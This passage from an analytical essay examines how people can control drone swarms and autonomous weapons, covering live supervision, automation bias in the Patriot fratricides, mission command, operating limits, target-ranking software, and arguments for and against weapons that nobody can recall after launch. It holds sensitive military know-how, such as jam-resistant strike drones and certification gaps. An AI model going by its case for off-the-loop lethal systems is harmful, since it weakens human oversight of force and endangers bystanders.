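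A lost link also affects the two arrangements differently. A rescue drone that needs approval keeps its package on board when it cannot reach the coordinator, so a fault or a jammer may stop the mission but won't cause an unapproved drop. A drone that acts unless someone stops it becomes an off-the-loop system when the link fails. Designers can instead have it hover or return home, as some drones in *FleetScape* did after losing their position signal. But an enemy could disable a weapon designed this way by jamming its link, so armed forces want drones that keep operating without the link.

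### When intervening makes things worse

Even a supervisor with plenty of time and a perfect link may send a command that does harm. A swarm takes time to settle after each instruction, and a second instruction that arrives too early can leave it in a worse state than if the operator had waited. Walker and colleagues studied this effect in 2012 as "neglect benevolence". The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) contrasts it with neglect tolerance, which is how well a machine performs while unattended. The survey suggests that an operator's display could estimate neglect benevolence from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm holds its direction and how well it stays together.

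In a hypothetical swarm, thirty drones are flying east when the operator tells them to head north. The message passes from neighbour to neighbour, and after a few seconds half of them have turned. The operator then orders a right turn of 90 degrees. If every drone follows that order from its present heading, the fifteen flying north turn east and the other fifteen turn south, splitting the swarm. A few seconds later, when all thirty were flying north, the same order would have sent them all east. An absolute command such as "head east" would avoid this split, but a similar problem can arise whenever a command's effect depends on a state that the operator cannot see or has misjudged.

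The operator of a swarm may need to hold back, whereas fan-out is based on the assumption that a machine always benefits from attention. Emergency stops are particularly awkward because halting the drones while two groups are crossing may leave them hovering in each other's way, but waiting for them to settle may allow the harm that the operator wanted to prevent. An operator therefore needs to know in advance how the swarm responds to a stop in the middle of each manoeuvre, and testing the button on a parked drone will not show this.

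Human input can also improve a swarm's performance. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) cites earlier experiments on swarms that foraged for resources. The swarms did best without operator influence in simple environments, but in complex ones they did best when an operator could select robots to direct. This is consistent with the case for supervision, since people can help most when the swarm's own rules are poorly suited to its surroundings.

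People may also prefer a kind of control that gives worse results. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people each had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen using a simulated sheepdog. When participants steered the dog directly with a joystick, they penned about 10 animals on average. With buttons that told it to circle the flock or push from behind, they penned about 20 and reported less workload. Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, and one explained, "I like to have control over the agent at all times". On Dennett's definition of control, that participant was mistaken about the control the joystick gave, at least over the flock. Unlike most robot swarms, the animals could not receive commands, so the size of the difference may not be the same for drones.

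### Trusting the machine too much

A person who has to approve every action may stop examining each one. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, leads people to accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the machine has not flagged. This habit can form because careful checking usually just confirms what the screen already showed. An operator who approves everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time. But if the system is a group of armed machines, and the share of its mistakes that the operator catches falls from four in five to one in five, the number of wrongful strikes per 100 proposed rises from 1 to 4.

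The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American Patriot air defence system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and guides interceptors to them. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen aboard. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

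The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A human was in the loop but had too little time and information to correct the machine.

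*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and studies failures involving four systems, including Patriot. Bode and Watts argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have little to do most of the time, then have to overrule a fast and complicated system within moments. Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control of a targeting decision. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice rather than over-trust it. They also want operators to be able to abort an attack.

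Because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, their cases cannot show how often human supervision fails or how often it prevents a disaster. Air defence crews also face incoming missiles, so hesitating can lead to deaths as well, whereas a rescue coordinator usually has more time. But a Patriot battery is in one place and has a narrow task. A swarm's supervisor may have to check many choices at once, some of which make sense only to someone who knows what the other machines are doing.

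### What one approval covers

In recent drone tests, a single approval has started a long series of automated actions. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three armed drones to destroy three separate targets, according to Auterion, whose software coordinated them. Auterion calls it the first live-fire demonstration by any company of one person commanding several small, expendable strike drones at once. According to Army Recognition, a defence news site, the operator set the objectives and authorised lethal force, and the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach to the targets.

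The operator took part in the decision to use force, but not in the flying that followed. This division is reasonable if the target is certain and nothing near it changes. On a closed range, it makes little difference whether a drone approaches from the left or the right. In a town, the route may determine whether the drone passes over a school, and someone may walk up to the target after the operator has approved the strike. The approval rests on what the operator knew when giving it, so it becomes less reliable as time passes before impact, unless the operator keeps watching and can call the drone off.

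An operator may approve an attack and then not supervise it. OODA Loop's *The robots are coming* (2024) quotes a story about Ukraine in which an operator named Sherstyuk said his role "only takes pushing three buttons". He marked targets on a map and pressed start. Two reconnaissance drones chose their own routes, and two bombers followed and found the targets. Sherstyuk approved the attack, then took a phone call from his son while the drones carried it out.

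Jamming can prevent even an operator who is watching from intervening. An Auterion representative told Janes (2026), a defence publisher, that the company's software is designed to withstand electronic warfare. This makes a drone more likely to reach an approved target, but if the drone can finish its attack without a link to the operator, the operator may be unable to withdraw approval.

The Florida test provides little evidence about emergent behaviour, because three drones with three separate targets have few opportunities to interfere with one another. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, says that "single operator, multi-platform" describes current technology better than "swarm". The scope of an approval matters more as groups grow. An operator who approves a strike on one particular tank has judged that tank.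 Approving strikes on any tanks the drones find in a square kilometre sets a goal and a boundary but leaves the judgement about each vehicle to the machines.

### Displays, alerts and training

Supporters of live supervision reply that many of these failures come from poor equipment and preparation. Better displays may help, since people who know more about a swarm seem to guide it better. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to steer simulated robots around hazards towards a target. In the second round of tasks, those who answered more questions correctly when the experimenters paused the task tended to get their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and final distance). The researchers chose to analyse this round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the figure may overstate the relationship. People's ratings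 of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance, which suggests that asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are.

A display can also show what is likely to happen next. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) gave operators predictions from a formal model, a mathematical description of the mission from which software can calculate the chances of different results. Sixty people each ran two simulated missions, using between 4 and 10 drones to deliver 40 parcels in six minutes on a fixed budget. In one mission, the screen showed the time by which the model gave a 99% chance of success, and how adding or removing a drone would change it.

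With the predictions, people completed 39.55 deliveries on average instead of 38.80, and finished in 314 seconds instead of 329. Their workload hardly changed. The gain was statistically significant but small, perhaps partly because most people nearly finished the job without help. The model predicted an outcome without having to predict which drone would deliver which parcel, so operators can benefit from outcome-level predictions during a mission. But the experimenters had removed unexpected drone losses from the simulation, and they did not test how people would respond to inaccurate predictions. In a less orderly mission, a wrong forecast presented with high confidence could encourage automation bias.

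Alerts let operators ignore drones that are working normally. One pilot who tried *FleetScape* suggested reporting only complex errors that needed a person to solve. Hunt and colleagues expect software to take over most monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. This would raise the fan-out considerably. However, alerts catch only problems that designers have thought to measure. If all thirty rescue drones circle a campfire, each may report a healthy battery, a good signal and a warm spot below. To notice the problem, operators would need an alert based on how much of the valley had been searched.

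Training can teach operators when to wait, when to doubt the machine and how to recognise its false alarms. The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew had not practised these skills enough. Bode and Watts consider stringent training necessary but warn that it is "not a panacea", because it cannot give people more time or make a complex system simple. Practice did not always help in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*. The typical distance between the robots and the target fell from 7.8 metres on the first attempt to 2.5 on the second when hazards appeared at random places, but rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5 when the hazards moved around.

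## Supervision of the whole group: setting goals and limits in advance

Even with good displays and thorough training, one person cannot pay attention to every machine in a large swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that directly controlling individual robots would be impossible and counterproductive, and that human control has to shift towards the whole swarm as it grows. In their example, an operator chooses a target and authorises the swarm to attack it. The swarm then selects which drones will go, based on their distance from the target and what they carry, so the operator can't predict which drone will strike and has little need to know.

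Over-the-loop control extends this to the whole mission. On this view, a commander has to direct the group and limit what it can do, but doesn't have to foresee each move. The commander can do both before launch, with maps, legal advice and time to think, whereas the Patriot crew had about a minute. Larger groups take little extra work, and the commander has to predict only whether the results will be acceptable.

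### Mission command

Armies have long worked this way with people. In mission command, a superior states what a unit must achieve and why, and subordinates choose the means. Historians usually trace the idea to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that a column of trucks can cross the river, but the lieutenant arrives to find the bridge in ruins. An order that said only "hold the bridge" would now be useless. A lieutenant who knows that the trucks must cross can look for a ford, even though the captain didn't foresee the need for one.

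Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote Indian doctrine that commanders should describe the "what" and not specify the "way". The amount of freedom subordinates get varies. Russian commanders tend to develop the course of action themselves, and air forces often keep tighter central control than armies, partly because they have few aircraft to share out. In every case, subordinates must stay within the commander's intent and constraints.

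A swarm would take over the lowest level of this hierarchy. People would still set the objectives, develop the target list and decide which weapons to use and under what conditions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that, after launch, the swarm could be said to exercise tactical control over its members, meaning that it directs their local movements in detail. Some experts therefore speak of commanding a swarm rather than controlling it.

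Under NATO's doctrine of mission command, commanders continue to check that subordinates are carrying out their intent after the order is given. A lieutenant who found a bridge in ruins would normally report it. Similarly, a rescue coordinator can check how much of a valley the drones have covered. Operators can't check on a swarm that is out of contact, so the order has to be right at launch.

### A group steadier than its members

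Commanding a group as a single unit makes sense only if the group is dependable. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that emergent behaviour may make the individual drones in a swarm less predictable while making the swarm more reliable. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by Halcon. He expects a swarm of these drones to use its members in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways, which would also make it harder to defend against and more likely to achieve its objective. He therefore thinks that critics who object to unpredictable drones and supporters who praise a reliable swarm can both be right.

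Trusilo presents this as a possibility and offers no measurements. Whether it is true depends on what counts as reliable. Suppose each of thirty rescue drones has a 10% chance of finding a lost hiker and a 1% chance of hitting a power line, independently of the others. There is then a 96% chance that at least one drone finds the hiker and a 26% chance that at least one hits the line. Adding drones raises both chances, so a larger group is more reliable at tasks that need only one success but less reliable at avoiding any failure. Trusilo's example is about achieving an objective, where numbers help, but people near the target have more reason to worry about the worst thing any single drone does. Coordination can raise or lower these chances, because a drone that detects the line can warn the rest, but a shared mapping error can send them all into it.

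### Steering the group

Operators can steer a whole group by tuning the rules that its members follow. The flock in the simulated sheepdog experiment by Yadav and colleagues shows how this works. At each step, every animal updates its velocity v to

v + w₁S + w₂A + w₃C + w₄R

Here S pushes the animal away from its neighbours, A turns it towards their average heading, C draws it towards the middle of them, and R drives it away from the dog when the dog is near. The weights w set how strongly each influence acts. Raising w₃ pulls the flock together without the operator having to message any particular animal. Participants penned more animals from a tight flock than from a loose one, which tended to break into smaller groups. The weight describes how each animal responds to its neighbours, but the operator cares about whether the flock splits. Operators usually learn how the two are connected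 by trying different settings.

Another method is to steer a few robots and let the others follow. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army article, cites a proposal by Walker and colleagues that people guide selected leaders, so that robots with their own local goals still pursue one overall goal. This takes few commands, but an enemy who can identify the leaders knows which robots to destroy. A swarm needs no leaders if its robots reach agreement by voting or by bidding for tasks, and the operator then has to instruct the whole group.

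An operator can direct a whole group of robots with a playbook. The operator calls a named tactic, such as surrounding a building, and software turns it into tasks for each machine. Plays in team sports and battle drills for soldiers work similarly, letting people coordinate with little talking. DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme developed tactics of this kind for swarms of up to about 250 robots in cities. In 2019 an expert told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that people were still a long way from being able to direct so many robots intuitively.

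At one of OFFSET's field tests, Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020) tried a more flexible kind of command, which they describe in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*. An operator shaded areas of interest on a tablet whose surface felt different over buildings and open ground, so that the operator could find places without looking down. Four rovers then planned their own routes, inside a box that the team had defined by GPS coordinates. Each rover tried to reduce the mismatch between where the group had spent its time and where the operator wanted it to. Up to a constant, the mismatch is

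E = Σ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

The software breaks both maps into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. For each pattern k, φₖ is the amount in the wanted map and cₖ is the amount in the rovers' record. Λₖ makes coarse patterns count for more than fine ones. When E is small, the group divides its time among areas in proportion to their importance. If the rescue coordinator gave the riverbank three times the total weight of the upper slopes, thirty drones flying for 40 minutes would spend about 900 of their 1,200 drone-minutes on the riverbank. A rover that loses contact tries to cover the whole map by itself.

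The rovers' method also combines the operator's wishes with what the robots discover. In a simulation by Prabhakar and colleagues, the robots converged on an object they had been sent to find and avoided a device that could disable them, while covering the areas the user had shaded. If an operator shades the riverbank, the robots may therefore spend less time there than expected, because they are also responding to what they have found. A lieutenant makes similar trade-offs but, unlike the swarm, can explain them over the radio.

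### Herding a group by its outline

In the experiment Yadav and colleagues published in November 2026, control is still more indirect because the operator can command only the sheepdog. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and used both the joystick and the buttons. With each interface, they completed a practice round, then one scored round with a tight flock and one with a loose flock. The experimenters varied the order of the interfaces and flocks between participants.

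With the buttons, the participant chose a manoeuvre and the software worked out the geometry. It drew the flock's outline as a rubber band stretched around the animals would, then found the outline's centre C and the distance R from there to the furthest corner. The "drive" button sent the dog to the point

P = C − (R + d)u

where u is the direction from the flock to the pen and d is a safety margin. This point is always just outside the flock, on the side away from the pen, so the animals move towards the pen as they retreat from the dog. Two more buttons sent the dog round the left or right of the flock, and another made it stop.

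Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores mental demand, effort, frustration and three other aspects on a 21-point scale. The average was 11.87 with the joystick and 9.66 with the buttons, which also doubled the number of animals penned. The loose flock was much harder to pen but did not significantly change the workload. Yadav and colleagues had expected the buttons to help most with the loose flock, but the benefit did not differ significantly between flocks. Their results support commanding the group as a whole, but not the stronger claim that this helps most when the group is unruly.

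Fourteen participants wanted a mixture of the two interfaces. One liked the buttons but sometimes found the dog's path round the flock too tight and wanted to adjust it. Being able to adjust the path would also help when the outline is misleading. If one animal strays 20 metres from the centre of a flock that is otherwise 5 metres in radius, R rises above 15 metres, and the dog may wait too far back to push the others. Yadav and colleagues avoided this problem by making the software ignore separate groups of one or two animals. That is sensible for sheep, but one or two armed drones that stray from their group may be the ones that most need attention. The software also knew every animal's exact position, and the ground was flat and free of obstacles.

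### Limits on area, time, targets and numbers

Steering sets a group's goals, and operating limits restrict what it may do to reach them. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) explains that someone who gives instructions in advance needs "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine the situations that the machine may meet and the moral risks in them. Its example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it without further human input. Because of the time limit, the user has to think only two hours ahead. The Harpy is also not meant for highly unpredictable places such as cities.

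Limits differ in what they leave to the machines and in what has to work for the machines to obey them:

| Limit | What people settle before launch | What the drones still settle | What obeying it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Where they may act | What they do there | A reliable position |
| Time | When they must stop | What they do until then | A clock |
| Target type | What kinds of object they may strike | Whether a given object is of that kind | Accurate recognition |
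| Number of strikes | The most they may carry out | Which strikes to carry out | A count of the others' strikes |

A time limit is the easiest to enforce, because each drone can carry its own clock. A cap on the group's total number of strikes is much harder. If thirty drones are allowed ten strikes between them, and a ridge blocks communication between two halves of the group before the first strike, each half might count only its own strikes and the total could reach twenty. The commander can prevent this by arming only ten drones, with one munition each, but those ten may not be where they are needed. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants some limits of this kind written into law. That would also raise the question of whether anyone can verify that a swarm will keep to them.

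### What a map leaves open

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed a button to start it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026). A pilot with a working link stood by throughout but did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map people had drawn.

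A boundary on a map can limit where a drone may strike, but it doesn't determine which of several vehicles in the area the drone will hit, or ensure that the drone has recognised them correctly. This hardly matters on a test range, because the organisers decide what stands there. On a road that refugees also use, the same boundary would leave the most important decision, which vehicle to hit, to the software.

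People can also shape the choice of target through the ranking. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the Swedish company behind the software, describes the method as used in a winter demonstration at Karlskoga. It lists a different drone and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so it may concern another flight. The software scored each detected object with a weighted formula, using criteria that people can set for each mission, and updated the ranking as the drone flew. The selected target could change without operator input. Setting the weights is much like stating a commander's priorities, but some object will always rank first, even if every candidate is a poor target, so someone also has to set a minimum score below which the drone attacks nothing.

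Scaleout also sells a system that can send updated recognition models to entire swarms "without manual intervention". After such an update, the drones might apply a limit such as "military vehicles only" to different objects, even though its wording had not changed. The January strike involved one drone, so it is no evidence of how a group would behave inside the same map.

### When limits remove what the commander wanted

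Critics of over-the-loop control object that limits tight enough to guarantee safety may also prevent the adaptation that made the swarm attractive. A rule that keeps the rescue drones 20 metres up near the power line will also stop them from descending to look at someone sheltering beneath it. This restriction usually matters little in a search, but an armed swarm hunting fighters in a crowded town could do almost nothing under a limit that protected everyone.

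John F. Schmitt, who wrote the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, applied complexity theory to war in a 1997 essay, *Command and (Out of) Control*. He advised commanders to keep their forces near the edge of being "out of control", where they adapt best. If he is right, a commander who insists on certainty ends up with a slow force that the enemy can predict.

But Schmitt was writing about people, and training, the law and conscience still restrain Marines who have outrun their orders. A swarm has only the restraints its designers built in, and its operators may not know where the edge is until the swarm has crossed it. Schmitt's advice is also about beating an enemy, and a force that adapts well enough to do that may still harm bystanders. A commander can follow part of the advice by leaving routes, formations and timing open while setting firm limits on who and what the swarm may attack.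 This helps less in the crowded town, where the drones still have to determine who is a permitted target.

### Whether a machine understands an order

The captain's order worked because the lieutenant understood its purpose. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* points out that human goals are largely qualitative but a machine's must be quantitative, so people have to translate their purpose into a function for the machine to optimise. "Find the hikers" might become "inspect as many warm spots as possible", which a swarm could satisfy by repeatedly inspecting the same herd of deer.

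van Diggelen and colleagues therefore require anyone who controls a machine through goals to understand how it turns them into actions. They give satellite navigation as an easy case. A driver who enters a destination knows the roads and knows that the software obeys basic traffic rules, and needs no knowledge of its inner workings. A hard case is the weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by campaigners, in which tiny drones hunt people from photographs of their faces. The operator would have to know what the drones do about lookalikes, half-hidden faces and targets surrounded by bystanders, and van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that anyone would. They rule out goals as vague as "win the battle" altogether.

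They say that the operator must be able to predict the robot's actions, which sounds like a demand for action-level predictability. But the driver in their own example may have no idea which streets the route will use, and knows only that it will be legal and lead to the right place. Outcome-level predictability is enough in that case. The *Slaughterbots* weapon is unacceptable because its operator can't predict even that the outcomes will be acceptable.

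Human subordinates misunderstand orders too, so armies have them explain their plan before they set out. Simulation could serve a similar purpose for a swarm. A coordinator who sees thirty simulated drones circling a herd of deer can rewrite the goal before the real ones take off. AI agents built on language models also narrow the gap between machines and human subordinates, since they accept orders, and the reasons for them, in ordinary language. In 2025 van Diggelen and colleagues judged such models insufficient for human-level teamwork, but the models have improved a great deal since. Still, an agent that can repeat the reason for an order may not apply it as its commander would when circumstances change, such as when a bridge on the planned route is gone.

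### Judgement and punishment

A human subordinate also shares much of the commander's judgement about matters the order doesn't cover. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a drone photographing a village along a route that a person has planned to avoid its sacred buildings. The drone meets a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions. A human pilot who knew why the sacred buildings were off limits would probably turn away from the mourners as well. The drone flies on, and van Diggelen and colleagues count this as a failure of anticipation that could make the person lose meaningful control.

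An army can court-martial a soldier who ignores the limits of an order, but it cannot punish a drone. The threat of court-martial gives soldiers a reason to obey, and a trial gives victims someone who must answer for what happened. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that less direct forms of control make it easier for the person in charge to evade responsibility, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people share control.

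Defenders of over-the-loop control can reply that punishment deters people from acting on fear, revenge and greed, which drones don't have, so a machine that reliably keeps to its limits doesn't need that deterrent. For the victims' sake, an armed force can name a commander before launch who will answer for the goal, the limits and the decision to use the swarm. This works well when the commander was careless, for example by leaving a hospital inside the boundary. But if the limits were sensible and the drones combined their actions in a way that no reasonable person would have expected, punishing the commander would be unfair, and there is no subordinate to question. Van Diggelen and colleagues see the difficulty of assigning responsibility as one reason to keep control as direct as the task allows. They would accept goals set in advance only for a compelling reason, such as a poor communications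 link, a need for radio silence, a pace too fast for people or more machines than people can follow.

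## The case for allowing systems that run without live supervision

Van Diggelen and colleagues treat setting goals in advance almost as a last resort. Other writers think that a person who sets the goals and limits well has enough control, even if nobody can watch the system or stop it after launch. They are mostly writing about single weapons, so their arguments need to be tested on groups of machines that respond to one another.

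### Weapons that nobody can recall

Nathan Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, defends off-the-loop weapons in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. In outline, he argues:

1. A person can control a weapon meaningfully without being able to guide or stop it after launch.
2. Whoever launches an off-the-loop weapon can rule out many outcomes beforehand.
3. If that person also knows the weapon well enough to foresee reasonably what it will bring about, the weapon extends the person's will, as simpler tools do.
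4. A person has meaningful control of a weapon that extends their will, and is responsible for its effects.
5. So a person can have meaningful control of an off-the-loop weapon.

The first premise rests on weapons that armies already use. Nobody can call back an artillery shell or a fire-and-forget missile, which finds its own way to the target. An anti-tank mine explodes long after the soldier who buried it has gone. Wood thinks it is clear that none of these weapons is inherently wrong. He is responding to campaigners such as Article 36, who want human control over each attack. By that standard, he says, states would have to give up missile defences that often fire without human approval or supervision. They might also lose weapons that scatter small munitions over an area, because the person firing one cannot foresee the exact conditions when it opens.

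In support of the second premise, Wood describes three kinds of limit. Hardware sets the firmest limits, since a drone with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also limit where and when a weapon operates. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are asleep and enemy tanks are still in the field. Finally, users can set what the weapon must detect before it attacks, including the required confidence level, which markings rule out a strike and which sensors have to agree.

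Requiring sensors to agree can greatly reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose radar, a microphone and a ground-vibration sensor each mistake a bulldozer for a tank one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent and the weapon attacks only when all three agree, it attacks one bulldozer in a thousand. It also misses more tanks. If each sensor recognises nine tanks in ten, all three agree on only 73 in 100. But a bulldozer is big, loud and heavy, so it may well fool all three sensors at once. Wood suggests adding a camera where tanks and bulldozers mix, which makes sense because a camera is likely to make different mistakes.

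Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop. He also thinks some systems with a human in the loop threaten control more than off-the-loop weapons do. Software that recommends targets can lead people to hand over their judgement, through automation bias among other things, whereas someone launching an off-the-loop weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand. This contrast is weaker if the same kind of software also proposes the search area and target settings, since the person launching the weapon may approve those just as passively.

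### Where the comparisons fail

Off-the-loop weapons may contain opaque AI, whose outputs even its makers can't fully explain. Wood compares using such a weapon to throwing a fragmentation grenade. The soldier can't predict where each fragment will go, but still decides where and when to throw the grenade and what precautions to take. Wood grants that opaque AI can make a weapon less predictable. He thinks this may breach the principle of distinction, because the user can no longer limit the weapon's effects, but it doesn't mean that the user has lost control.

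Grenade fragments are unpredictable, but the danger falls with distance from the explosion, and a manufacturer can measure how quickly by setting off enough grenades. Someone two streets away is safe. When a swarm is searching for targets, the danger depends on how its software classifies a person or vehicle, so a bus at the far edge of the search area may be as exposed as one in the middle. An enemy can also study what the drones respond to and put it next to a school.

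The other comparisons have similar gaps. An artillery crew chooses the coordinates before firing, and a pilot usually chooses the aircraft that a fire-and-forget missile will attack. A mine is closer to an autonomous swarm because it attacks whatever sets off its trigger, but it stays where someone put it. Wood's example is the anti-tank mine, but anti-personnel mines also act on a rule fixed in advance, and most states have renounced them by treaty, largely because a child can set one off as well as a soldier.

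None of these weapons exchanges information with its neighbours, and a limit that works for one machine can fail when machines interact. Suppose each drone may attack only when it is at least 90% confident that it has found a tank. One drone starts with even odds that an object is a tank or a bulldozer, then gets a radar return that is three times as likely to come from a tank as from a bulldozer. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%, so it holds its fire and reports the finding to a neighbour. If the neighbour passes the report back and the first drone counts it as new evidence, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the drone attacks. Engineers know about this double counting and can guard against it.

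Wood's best reply is that his cruder limits don't depend on how the drones interact. However badly thirty drones confuse one another, they can't strike after their batteries run out or with munitions they don't carry. A commander can therefore tolerate a lot of confusion if the drones are sent only where everything they might strike is a lawful target.

Even a firm opponent such as Ramos (2026) accepts, in *We Shot the Wrong People*, that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He rejects them for close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers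 were wounded. He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. However, his story also shows that an experienced person with several sources of information can make the wrong decision, which leads some people to ask whether a machine would do better.

### Certifying the weapon before use

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly a red herring in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She doubts that control means much when someone releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or when a pilot under fire has moments to spot a mistake on a screen. She argues that the most meaningful decision is made earlier, when people choose which targets to attack and under what conditions.

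She proposes "meaningful human certification" in two layers. First, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which it remains so. Then the weapon's makers and the armed forces that buy it have to show, through rigorous testing, that it can identify and engage such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

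Two accidents illustrate her reasoning. In 1994 American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had led to the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away.

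Cummings thought in 2019 that people make many mistakes against moving or unidentified targets, but that computer vision was even less reliable. She judged machines already better than pilots against fixed and well-mapped targets, citing the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can strike within metres of its target from over 1,000 miles away. In her view, such weapons go wrong only when someone picks the wrong target or enters it incorrectly. The embassy bombing was such a failure, and a better weapon would still have hit the embassy. She accepts this, but replies that it is at least clear who was accountable.

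Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2019, so her verdict on the technology is more dated than her standard. She argues that if autonomous weapons could meet that standard against moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them. For a swarm, though, beating the human error rate may not be enough. If pilots would choose the wrong target in 5% of 100 strikes, and a swarm in 3% of the 500 it makes possible, wrongful strikes would rise from 5 to 15. A certificate would therefore need to cap the number of strikes as well as the error rate.

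Cummings also admitted that nobody knew how to certify such systems. Engineers could not predict when vision software would misidentify an object, such as a familiar vehicle lying on its side. Lower error rates don't solve this problem, because a system that rarely fails may still fail without warning in a situation its testers never tried.

### When the certified system changes

A certificate is evidence about a system as it was when engineers tested it. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka pointed out in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems* (2018) that verification methods usually assume a system will never change its behaviour. Learning changes a system's behaviour, so anything it learns after the tests may invalidate the results.

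Wood avoids this problem by excluding weapons that learn in the field, and calls the exclusion crucial to his argument. But the exclusion fits awkwardly with one of his own examples, a thermostat that adjusts an office's temperature according to how warm the owner feels and may use machine learning to improve. Wood says the owner has meaningful control of it. If so, learning doesn't by itself remove control, and the reason for excluding learning weapons must be that their mistakes can kill.

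Excluding systems that change their own rules during use still doesn't keep a group's behaviour the same. In an experiment where ants chose between two branches of a bridge, the ants never changed their rule, but the pheromone already laid changed which branch they took. Drones that share a map or react to one another's reports can likewise behave differently at the end of a mission than at the start, even though their software hasn't changed.

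Changing the size of the group matters too. Thirty drones form 435 pairs in which one drone might interfere with the other, and three hundred form 44,850. Certifying one drone, or thirty, is therefore weak evidence of how three hundred will behave.

Supporters of certification can answer that regulators should certify the group as well as the machine. A certificate might cover up to thirty drones running one version of the software, over open country and out of radio range of any other swarm. The drones could record what they encounter but learn from it only between missions, with new tests before the next flight. This would work best for a swarm that changes slowly, such as one that searches the same mountains every winter. In war, the certificate would be hard to keep up to date. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as familiar from Ukraine that battlefield technology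 changes faster than military institutions do, and an army under attack may not wait for another round of tests. Regulators would also have to decide how much testing a group needs, which depends on the statistics of rare failures.

### The commander's duty of precaution

Michael N. Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, reached a similar position on legal grounds. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he argued that a weapon is not unlawful in itself just because no person is involved in a particular engagement. The people who plan and decide on an attack still have a duty of precaution when they use an autonomous weapon. A commander is responsible for sending one into a setting it can't handle, and anyone who programs one to commit a war crime is responsible for doing so. Commanders must also choose another weapon if it is feasible to use and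 would cause less civilian harm for the same military gain.

On this view, the law requires a person to use the weapon in a way that respects distinction and proportionality, and the weapon itself doesn't have to understand either. That answers the objection that machines can't reason about law, but the person must know enough to judge. A commander who can't estimate what a swarm will do in a town can't weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and so has no lawful basis for launching it there.

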